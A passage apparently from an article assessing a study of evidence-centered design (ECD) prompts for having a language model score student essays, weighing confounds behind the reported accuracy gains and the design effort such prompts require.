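The largest gain, 22 percentage points, is the hardest to attribute to ECD. The conventional prompt gave each example story with its score, while the ECD prompt added the evidence in the story and the reason for the score. A conventional prompt can include such explanations without using ECD, and might then have done nearly as well. The gain of 7 or 8 points for prompts without examples avoids this problem, but the ECD prompt may have helped there simply by being more detailed. The results also come from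 one model and three writing tasks.

The study measured accuracy rather than cost. People have to design and test a prompt before a model can cheaply apply it to thousands of essays. The researchers acknowledge that their seven-step procedure takes time and knowledge of assessment that individual teachers may not have. They suggest ready-made templates and shared collections of tested prompts, which would spread the design work over many users.
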